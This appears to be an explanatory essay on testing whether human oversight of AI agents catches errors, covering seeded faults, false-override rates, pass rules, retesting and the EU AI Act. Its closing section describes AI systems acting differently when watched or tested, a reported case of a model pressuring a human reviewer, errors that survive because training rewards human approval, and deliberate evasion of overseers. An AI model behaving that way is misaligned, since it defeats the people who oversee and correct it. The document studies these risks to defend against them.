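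It is hard to match planted bugs to natural ones because a firm knows only the natural bugs that somebody has found. A program might contain 100 easy bugs, of which reviewers find 90, and 100 hard ones, of which they find 10. A tester who copies only easy bugs will see reviewers find 90 percent of the planted bugs, assume that the 100 natural bugs they found are also 90 percent of the total, and conclude that they missed about 11 when they actually missed 100. Automated tests and AI reviewers make this error worse if they remove the easy bugs before people see the code. The tester should therefore put planted bugs through the same checks and count only those that reach a person.

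Another method estimates how many bugs reviewers missed without planting any. Two reviewers check the same code separately. If one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the first reviewer found two-thirds of the second's bugs. Assuming the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the bugs, there are 30 in total. Together the reviewers found 25, so they missed about five. But if both tend to find the same easy bugs, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. Tufano and colleagues list an early experiment by Runeson and Wohlin that used eight people's reviews to compare three ways of estimating the number of bugs in a program.

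A firm can check either estimate against bugs that turn up later. If it estimates that reviewers missed 60 bugs, and customers and auditors then find 80 in the same code, the estimate was too low. Finding only 20 would not show that it was too high, because the other 40 may still be undiscovered.

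## Counting false alarms and comparing with no oversight at all

If a test counts only missed faults, an employee in case A would pass it by refusing every deletion. The firm could get the same protection by switching the agent off, so the tester also has to count false overrides.

### Skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones and how inclined they are to reject outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

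| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False override | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of correct ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well the overseer tells the two apart:

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

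The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(5%) is −1.64. Someone who overrides outputs at random has the same rate for both kinds, and therefore a d′ of 0, however many faults they happen to stop. A second number, the criterion, measures how much evidence the overseer needs before rejecting something:

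> c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-override rate)]

A negative c means that the overseer leans towards rejecting, and a positive c that the overseer leans towards accepting.

Suppose Maria and Tom each catch 85 percent of faults, but Maria wrongly stops 5 percent of correct outputs and Tom wrongly stops 40 percent. Maria's d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes faulty outputs from correct ones, is 2.68, and Tom's is 1.29. If Tom stopped only 5 percent of correct outputs, with the same d′, he would catch only 36 percent of faults, so most of his catches come from his greater readiness to stop outputs.

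*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test made only of faults can miss, although its overseers were five AI models, not people. The models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how another AI had supposedly checked them. When the evidence didn't name the restaurant it described, adding this account raised the share of wrong recommendations the models rejected from about 99 percent to 100 percent. But it also raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39 percent to 60 percent. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, measured by d′, hardly changed (2.4 without the account and 2.7 with it), so the account mainly made them more likely to reject any recommendation.

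In the invented result for case A, 32 of 59 employees prevented the harm, and the staff rejected 4 percent of sound deletions. If we treat the group as a single overseer, its d′ is about 1.9 and its c about 0.8, a strong lean towards approval like the one Caruso and colleagues found when targets are rare. If the staff only became more suspicious, they would have to reject about 20 percent of sound deletions to catch 85 percent of faulty lists. A screen that made live accounts easier to recognise could raise the hit rate without making staff reject more sound deletions. These figures are rough because the formulas assume bell curves of equal width. Each person also saw only one surprise fault, which is far too few to calculate an individual d′.

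### Why overseers stop objecting

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are faulty, and Maria oversees it with the rates given above.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Good actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 17 of Maria's 66 overrides, about a quarter, are right. That share falls when the agent makes fewer errors. If only five of the 1,000 actions were faulty, she would make about 50 false overrides for every four catches, and 8 percent of her overrides would be right.

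A false override immediately stops work, and somebody has to investigate a problem that doesn't exist. A missed fault may never be discovered. Experiments over two decades have consistently found that people respond to alarms less often when fewer of them prove real. Overseers and the managers who hear their objections probably also take those objections less seriously when fewer prove correct, though this is an inference.

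Maria might respond by demanding more evidence before she overrides, until she wrongly stops only 1 percent of good actions. With the same d′, she would then catch 64 percent of faults instead of 85. More than half of her overrides would be right, which would feel like progress, but she would miss seven faults instead of three. A test can capture this effect only if false overrides have their usual consequences. If nobody complains about delays during the test, participants have less reason to avoid false overrides than they do at work.

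The tester must also decide beforehand which objections count as false alarms. A question that the agent answers in seconds does little damage, and a user who changes their mind hasn't misjudged the agent. It seems reasonable to count only rejections that delay or alter sound work. Someone other than the overseer has to confirm that the work was sound.

### What to compare the overseer with

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Measuring that impact requires a comparison, and three comparisons are useful.

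| Comparison | How to get it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Calculate what would have happened if the overseer had approved every output in the test | Do the overseer's decisions improve on a rubber stamp? |
| AI alone | Run the agent with nobody to ask | Does the agent work differently without an overseer? |
| Human alone | Give people the same task without the AI | Are the AI and its overseer better than the old way of working? |

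In Maria's case, always accepting would be right 98 percent of the time, while she is right in 948 of 1,000 cases, or 95 percent. But she lets through three faults instead of 20, while making 49 false overrides. Leaving aside her time, her review is worthwhile if a fault does more than about three times as much harm as a false override. If a fault does more than about 310 times as much harm, rejecting everything would be better still, which means not using the agent.

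The calculation for case A is less favorable to oversight because faulty lists are rare. If each of the 240 employees works 250 days a year and handles two sound deletions a day, the firm handles 120,000 sound deletions a year. Rejecting 4 percent of them produces 4,800 false overrides, while the staff stop about one of the year's two faulty lists. At five minutes per false override, the firm spends 400 hours of staff time, on top of the time spent checking, to prevent about one loss of customers' data.

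A human-alone comparison can use the same people who oversee the AI. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser. The researchers chose the strongest agent they had tested, so that people wouldn't look useful just because the agent was poor. This design needs fewer participants, but it suits repeated trials better than a single surprise trial.

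Another option is to decide at random, case by case, whether the person sees the AI's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a method that uses such data to compare decisions made by a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone. When they applied it to judges' decisions on whether to require cash bail, the AI's risk recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate.

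### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Always accepting the AI's answer can be hard to beat. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, studied 106 UK-based freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 75 percent of them correctly.

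For each question, participants first estimated which answer was right. They then read the AI's answer, knowing that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave a third. Half of the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to research.

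| Approach | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's answer | 75% |
| See the AI's answer, then research | 74% |
| See the AI's answer and suggestions, then research | 73% |
| Research without any AI (10 people) | 73% |

Participants each spent about 16 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Many took the lack of contradiction as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search could have exposed an error. Experts judged that just 39 percent of the AI's suggestions would probably have helped with the questions it got wrong.

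The last row of the table comes from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90 and 88 percent, better than anyone who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored 58 and 50 percent, worse than almost everyone. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's own score, but we can't establish that from ten people who were not part of the random assignment. *Confirmation bias* also reports that confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

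A preliminary experiment with 192 people and a weaker model gave a similar result. After questioning the model, participants were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model alone. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. But in 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. The overseers therefore shouldn't get credit for all 72 corrections, and a tester needs to know what the AI proposed during the conversation as well as what it answers alone.

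These participants were not experts, and no question had more than two possible answers. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker where answers are easier to check. An employee in case A only has to check a payment date, which is much easier than researching surgery.

### What the reviews of human-AI teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of the AI systems tested were not generative. In October 2026, the same researchers returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies of generative AI and extract results from 420 papers. Both reviews report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

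| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The disappointing result has therefore persisted with generative AI. The newer figure of 0.35 is less certain than the size of the review suggests, because only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

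The average in the 2024 review also combines gains and losses. Teams did 0.46 better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People alone were right on about 81 percent of bird pictures, and with the AI they reached 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people went from 55 percent alone to 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

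People may also need a chance to learn this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten told participants in any condition whether the answers were right. When the AI explained its answers, teams that got this feedback outperformed the better of the person or AI alone by 0.30, while teams without it did worse by 0.31. The gain could be due to chance, and no study varied the feedback experimentally. Still, a firm could include feedback in its training, though not in the surprise test.

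Most of these experiments measured overall performance, not how well people prevented harm. An accuracy score counts a missed fault and a false override equally, so Maria would appear as a failure in such a review. The reviews are good evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically improve decisions, but they can't show that a firm should let an agent delete customer data unsupervised.

### How a less accurate person can help

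In-Mind gives the example of DocBot, an imaginary AI that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80 percent. Whether a doctor should oversee DocBot depends on which patients each of them misdiagnoses. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and two possible diagnoses, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to DocBot's. DocBot is wrong about 100 patients, and the doctor would be right about 80 of them. But the doctor would also be wrong about 180 of the 900 patients DocBot diagnoses correctly.

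| When the doctor overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Whenever they disagree | 80 | 180 | 80% |
| Mostly when DocBot is wrong | 50 | 20 | 93% |

Oversight improves accuracy here only if more than half of the overrides are right, so the doctor has to know when to step in. The doctor also has to be right about some of the patients DocBot misdiagnoses, or no override could correct anything. In the main study by Recchia and colleagues, if people's errors and the AI's had been unrelated, either the person or the AI, or both, would have been right on about 93 percent of questions. Participants who saw the AI's answers got 74 percent right, either because the errors overlapped or because people couldn't tell whose answer to trust.

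The most promising overseers are therefore people who know something the AI doesn't. An employee in case A, for example, might recognise a customer whose software connects automatically. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and AI together had answered factual questions better than either did alone. They suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything they do.

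Dividing the work may help more than having a person recheck all of it. In the 2026 review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was an exploratory comparison between studies. In case A, the agent could find unused accounts while employees confirmed only those with unusual payment records.

### A proposed joint pass rule

No published standard appears to combine missed faults and false overrides in one pass rule for AI oversight. The following rule is a proposal, with numbers for case A:

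1. A participant succeeds only if they prevent the harm and wrongly reject no more than one in five of the sound deletions they receive. At most four of the 59 participants may fail.
2. The group's results show, with 95 percent confidence, that staff wrongly reject less than 10 percent of sound deletions.

The individual limit stops people who reject everything from counting as successes. It has to be loose, because each participant sees only about 15 sound deletions before the fault. Someone who wrongly rejects 4 percent in the long run has a 12 percent chance of rejecting two or more of 15, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of rejecting four or more.

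The group limit should be based on how much staff time false overrides take. Suppose the firm would spend 600 hours of staff time to prevent one loss of data. If staff catch 85 percent of two faulty lists a year, they prevent an average of 1.7 losses, which would justify spending about 1,020 hours on false overrides. At five minutes each, that allows about 12,000 false overrides, or 10 percent of the firm's 120,000 sound deletions. A firm that also counted the time spent on checking would have to set a lower limit.

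The second requirement can be checked without seeding extra faults, because sound deletions occur anyway. The 885 sound deletions in the invented result count as only about 170 independent trials if two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. With 170 trials, the observed false-alarm rate must be below about 6 percent to support a true rate under 10 percent. The staff's 4 percent would pass, so they fail the joint rule only because 27 of them let the harm happen.

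The firm can keep its 5 percent limit on lucky passes, because a system that is inadequate on either requirement still has at most a 5 percent chance of meeting that requirement. But a good system can now fail in two ways. If 95 percent of staff would succeed, the group of 59 has an 83 percent chance of meeting the first requirement. If it has a 90 percent chance of meeting the second, and the two are independent, it has only a 75 percent chance of meeting both. Testing 80 people and allowing six failures would raise the chance of meeting both to about 80 percent.

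Case B takes more work, because reviewers see few changes that resemble the planted one and that somebody has already confirmed correct. The tester could plant one correct change for each of the 40 reviewers, at a different time from the faulty one. That would support a false-override rate below 10 percent only if none of the 40 wrongly blocked the correct change. A test that allowed one false override would need 46 reviewers.

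A human-alone group can cost more than the rest of the test. In case A, 30 percent of people working alone deleted live accounts, compared with 46 percent of supervisors. The firm would need about 140 people in each group, more than its whole staff, to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true difference of that size. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar dilemma for regulators, who must choose between cheap checklists that may miss ineffective oversight and experiments that few organisations can afford. They suggest turning to experiments when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. A firm with few staff can still calculate the result of always accepting and run the agent alone in a copy of its database, because neither comparison needs participants.

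## What a pass allows one to claim, and for how long

Suppose the firm in case A moves accounts with recent payments above the approve button and repeats the test with 59 employees who haven't taken part. This time 56 prevent the harm, and the staff stay within the limit on false overrides. The firm has passed, and it can write:

In March, an agent gave 59 randomly chosen operations staff, without warning, a list of 1,200 accounts to delete that included 30 live ones. Of the 59, 56 prevented the deletion of the live accounts. The staff were working normal shifts of about 40 requests and using version 7 of the approval screen. This result supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that at least 85 percent of such staff would succeed under the same conditions.

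Nobody will print that on a product page, and the shorter versions that people prefer tend to claim too much.

| Tempting sentence | Why the test doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| "Our staff catch 95 percent of the agent's errors" | The 95 percent describes the sample, and the test covered only one error |
| "A human can always override the agent" | Three of the 59 didn't, and the test covered only requests that wait for an answer |
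| "Our staff are certified overseers" | One trial per person shows almost nothing about any individual |
| "We have effective human oversight of AI" | The firm has other agents, other staff and other tasks |
| "The agent is safe" | The test didn't measure how often the agent makes errors |

A short sentence can still be accurate: "In a surprise test in March, 56 of 59 staff stopped the agent from deleting live accounts."

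### From a pass to a risk estimate

To find out how much harm remains, the firm has to combine the result with two other numbers:

> expected harm per year = faults per year × share missed × harm per missed fault

Suppose the agent produces a faulty list twice a year, and each list that gets through costs the firm €60,000. Without oversight, the expected loss is €120,000 a year. The test supports a miss rate of at most 15 percent, so the firm should plan for a yearly loss of 2 × 0.15 × €60,000, or €18,000. The sample's miss rate, three in 59, gives a best guess of about €6,100, but that figure doesn't allow for the chance that the true miss rate is higher than the sample's.

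The fault rate is uncertain too. If "twice a year" comes from two faulty lists in a single year's records, the true average could be as high as 6.3 a year (the 95 percent upper limit for a count of two). The expected loss would then be about €57,000. This is pessimistic, because it assumes both numbers are at the bad end of their ranges, but it suggests the firm might now learn more by counting faults better than by testing more people. The count has to include faulty lists that staff approved, or it will be too low.

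Suppose the agent also lists, once every two years, records that the law requires the firm to keep, and that each such error costs €200,000 if staff miss it. Nobody has tested whether staff catch this error, so the cautious assumption is that they miss it every time, which adds €100,000 a year. The pass then lowers the estimated annual total from €220,000 to €118,000, of which €100,000 comes from the error that the test didn't cover.

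Multiplying averages also underestimates the loss if staff are more likely to miss the faults that cause larger losses. This would happen if longer lists contained more live accounts and were read less carefully.

### What ends a result, and when to retest

A pass applies only as long as the conditions stated in the claim stay the same. A new model version may make different errors, or produce more convincing explanations for the same errors. A new interface changes what overseers can see, and a higher workload gives them less time to check each output.

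New staff can invalidate a result even if nothing else changes. Suppose 95 percent of the staff would have caught the fault at the time of the test. A third of the staff then leave, and only 60 percent of their replacements would catch it. Now about 83 percent of the staff would catch the fault, which is below what the firm claims.

Growing trust is harder to notice because it doesn't show up in a staff list or a version number. Suppose a better model produces a faulty list once every five years instead of twice a year. If staff still missed 15 percent of faulty lists, the firm would expect 0.03 losses a year. But if they get used to an agent that is almost always right and miss 60 percent, the firm should expect 0.12. That is still below the 0.3 it expected with the earlier model, but four times what it would calculate from the old test result.

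Langer and colleagues describe how often to repeat such tests, for instance after updates or staff changes, as one of the unsolved problems in testing oversight. The following rules are a proposal.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A new kind of serious error | Full surprise test for that error |
| A new approval screen or a new style of summary | Full surprise test |
| A new model version | Compare its errors and explanations with the old ones; full test if they differ, otherwise a ten-person check |
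| A workload above the tested range | Ten-person check at the new workload |
| A fifth of the staff replaced | Ten-person check among the newcomers |
| A year without any of these | Ten-person check |

The ten-person check is a surprise test meant only to detect a large decline. If three or more of the ten fail, the firm withdraws its claim and runs a full test. When the true level is 95 percent, this happens by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The check detects a fall to 50 percent 95 percent of the time, but a fall to 75 percent only about half the time. Passing the check doesn't renew the claim, because ten people are too few to support a claim of 85 percent. The claim therefore also needs an expiry date, perhaps two years after the full test.

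Each retest reduces the number of people who can still be surprised. The firm in case A has already involved 138 of its 240 employees. The remaining 102 are enough for one full test and four checks, so the firm has good reason to avoid redesigning the approval screen every few months.

### Monitoring after release

Between tests, the firm can monitor how oversight performs in daily work. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, lists three kinds of measure: whether overseers detect and override errors, whether they follow the oversight procedure, and how well the whole arrangement performs over the long term.

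The firm can keep planting known errors in the live queue, as airports do in baggage screening, and track the share that staff catch. A fall in that share is a reliable warning, but a high share is less informative because the planting itself makes staff more alert to those errors. The firm therefore shouldn't combine these results with those of the surprise test.

Like approval rates, override logs don't show what overseers missed. They are more useful if they record the circumstances of each override. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, raises the question of whether a hospital could show, six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation, what the doctor saw, the AI's stated confidence, and which model version produced the recommendation. Without these details, a firm can't tell whether an override was sound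 or which version of the system it concerned.

Reviews of approved outputs can reveal natural errors that overseers missed, but random samples are a poor way to find rare ones. If auditors check 300 approved deletions and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent were faulty. The firm in case A handles 120,000 sound deletions a year, so 1 percent would be about 1,200 faulty lists, but the firm is worried about one or two. An automatic search of all approved lists for recent payments would find them. Once the firm has such a search, it should run it before the deletion. Random audits remain useful for finding errors that nobody has thought of.

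When an error does get through, the firm should find out which step of the override failed and whether the conditions of the claim still applied. A single miss doesn't refute the claim, because with two faults a year and a claimed success rate of 85 percent, the firm should expect a miss about every three years. But if staff miss both faults in the first year, the claim becomes doubtful, because at 85 percent that would happen only about 2 percent of the time.

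### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, who uses it at work. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The agents in cases A and B probably fall outside this category, since one tidies a customer database and the other writes invoice software.

Article 14 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page) requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must deliver it so that overseers are "enabled" to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric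 identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to a summary by the German technology association VDE, deployers must also suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

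Neither article requires anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. On a narrow reading, a provider could comply by supplying a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" arguably calls for more, since it is hard to show that oversight is effective without evidence of its effects. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate, and passing a surprise test doesn't prove that a company complies.

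These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The design-change condition is much narrower than the retesting rules above, since doubling the workload or replacing all the staff would not change the design and so would not end the exemption.

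The European Union also softened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and by 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after release.

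The technical standard on human oversight could settle some of what the Act leaves open. Once the EU has officially adopted such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply. The draft, prEN 18229-3, appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. A Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité shows it as still under development, while the standard on quality management has already been published.

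DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which lists clauses on "Testing for automation bias", "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments". These closely match the problems that a surprise test examines. But the headings don't show whether the testing has to involve real overseers, or how many of them would have to succeed.

Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) advises building a "forced error mode", similar to a seeded fault, into high-risk systems to test users' judgement and whether they trust the system too much. The advice comes from its guide to human oversight, which isn't legally binding.

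### Should the law demand a test?

While the Act was still a proposal, the Parliament Magazine article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that the law assumes oversight works. The article begins with the self-driving test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The article also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice.

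The article acknowledges that human oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child welfare experts corrected faulty advice from an algorithm. Because success depends on the application, it proposes including randomised controlled trials in the checks that high-risk systems undergo before sale. If people can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in its current form.

The case for evidence is convincing, but a randomised trial alone wouldn't be enough. A trial could show beyond doubt that overseers reduce harmful errors by 40 percent, and 60 percent would still get through. The law would also need a pass criterion like the one in the driver test. And because the provider runs its checks before sale, the trial couldn't cover each buyer's staff and workload. It would make sense for the provider to test the design with typical users and, when the possible harm is serious, for the deployer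 to test its own staff.

The most obvious objection to these tests is their cost. Langer and colleagues point out that they require specialists in empirical research, that several studies may be necessary, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. Small companies would find this hardest. A provider can spread the cost of a design test over all its customers, and a surprise test takes little extra staff time because people do their normal work. Most of the expense is in preparing a convincing fault and keeping it harmless. That is still too much for a system whose errors are cheap to repair, so a general duty to test would be excessive. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and companies could justify whatever they did as the best possible option. Fixing the pass criterion in advance prevents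 this.

Overseers who know they are being tested behave differently, and usually perform better than they would in ordinary work, as the radiologists did when they knew they were in a study. A system that fails such a test is therefore unlikely to do better in practice, but a pass is much weaker evidence of how it will perform. Hiding the fault in ordinary work removes most of this problem. For example, an employer could plant an invented job applicant in a recruiter's queue. In emergency medicine, where a planted case could delay the treatment of a real patient, a simulation may be the only option.

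The objection about blame is more troubling. If a firm can show that 95 percent of its staff would have caught an error, it may treat the employee who missed it as negligent. Official guidance can encourage this. AESIA's passage on automation bias assigns final responsibility for a decision to the people who interact with the system. Monkhouse recounts that most of the blame for Herzberg's death fell on the safety driver. But the company's poor understanding of its system's limits also contributed, and the software was slow to classify a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian.

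A test can also protect overseers from unfair blame. A firm that accepts a detection rate of 85 percent has decided in advance that up to 15 of every 100 errors of the kind tested may get through, and the manager who accepted that figure should sign it. When 27 of 59 people miss the same fault, it is hard to argue that they were all careless. This protection depends on the firm publishing failed tests as well as successful ones, which the law could require.

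### When automation takes people out of the task

Monkhouse raises a deeper doubt about the automotive model. Controllability entered car safety through European research projects in the early 1990s, as the link between a dangerous event and an accident. It assumed, reasonably for the cars of the time, that the driver was always in control and therefore aware of the road, and could keep driving when a faulty system switched itself off. Engineers could rate controllability by judgement because cars changed slowly and their controls had hardly changed in a century.

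Automation undermines each of these assumptions, and Monkhouse concludes that it "potentially invalidates the risk model". Carmakers introduce automation because drivers make mistakes, yet they rely on the same drivers as the last safeguard when the automation fails.

Lane keeping assistance, which steers a car back when it drifts, can also make failures in the car's other systems harder to control. A driver who needs this help has probably stopped paying attention, and so may be slow to respond if the power steering fails. Engineers who rated that failure as easy to control assumed an attentive driver, so their rating may now be wrong even though the power steering hasn't changed.

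Monkhouse argues that controllability remains relevant for every level of automation short of a car that never needs a driver, but as a task that driver and automation share. Engineers should therefore specify who performs each part of the driving, who monitors it, and who keeps the car safe meanwhile. Monkhouse offers a method for analysing this that has been tried in case studies but still needs testing in ordinary product development.

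Monkhouse's criticism applies most directly to ratings that rest on assumptions. A surprise test after a long uneventful period measures what inattentive people actually do, so it can still produce a valid result. The implications for AI are inferences but seem sound. A firm shouldn't credit overseers with any ability to catch errors until it has tested them, especially if their only role is to wait for a rare fault. It should also reconsider its other safeguards when it introduces an agent. The developers in case B may once have noticed a bad database update because they had written the surrounding code. If an agent now writes that code, the firm can no longer assume they would notice, even though the update procedure is the same.

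### Faults that adapt to the overseer

The method's main limit is that it assumes faults don't adapt to the overseer. A capable AI system could, in principle, behave differently depending on who is watching or whether it seems to be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model in one of its tests had tried to pressure a human reviewer.

Even simple adaptation would make the risk estimate wrong. Suppose overseers catch 95 percent of faults during the first seven hours of a shift and 60 percent in the last hour. If faults arrive at random times, overseers miss about 9 percent of them. If every fault arrives in the last hour, they miss 40 percent. The surprise test would have measured the 9 percent miss rate correctly without revealing that it could rise to 40 percent.

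Adaptation doesn't require the AI to intend it. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of error, and staff catch and report 90 of them. The developer fixes those 90, and the ten left are the ones staff don't notice. Similarly, if a developer trains an agent on whether people approve its work, the training rewards an error that people overlook as much as a correct answer. In these cases, the firm can keep the test useful by regularly planting errors its staff have recently missed.

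Testing for deliberate evasion is much harder. Specialists can try to get harmful requests past overseers under controlled conditions, and the firm can report the worst result instead of the average. But even if the specialists fail, a more capable system might succeed. The firm should therefore state in writing that its claim covers mistakes but not deliberate evasion. To guard against evasion, the firm needs limits that hold whatever the overseer decides, such as a database rule that blocks the deletion of any account with a recent payment.
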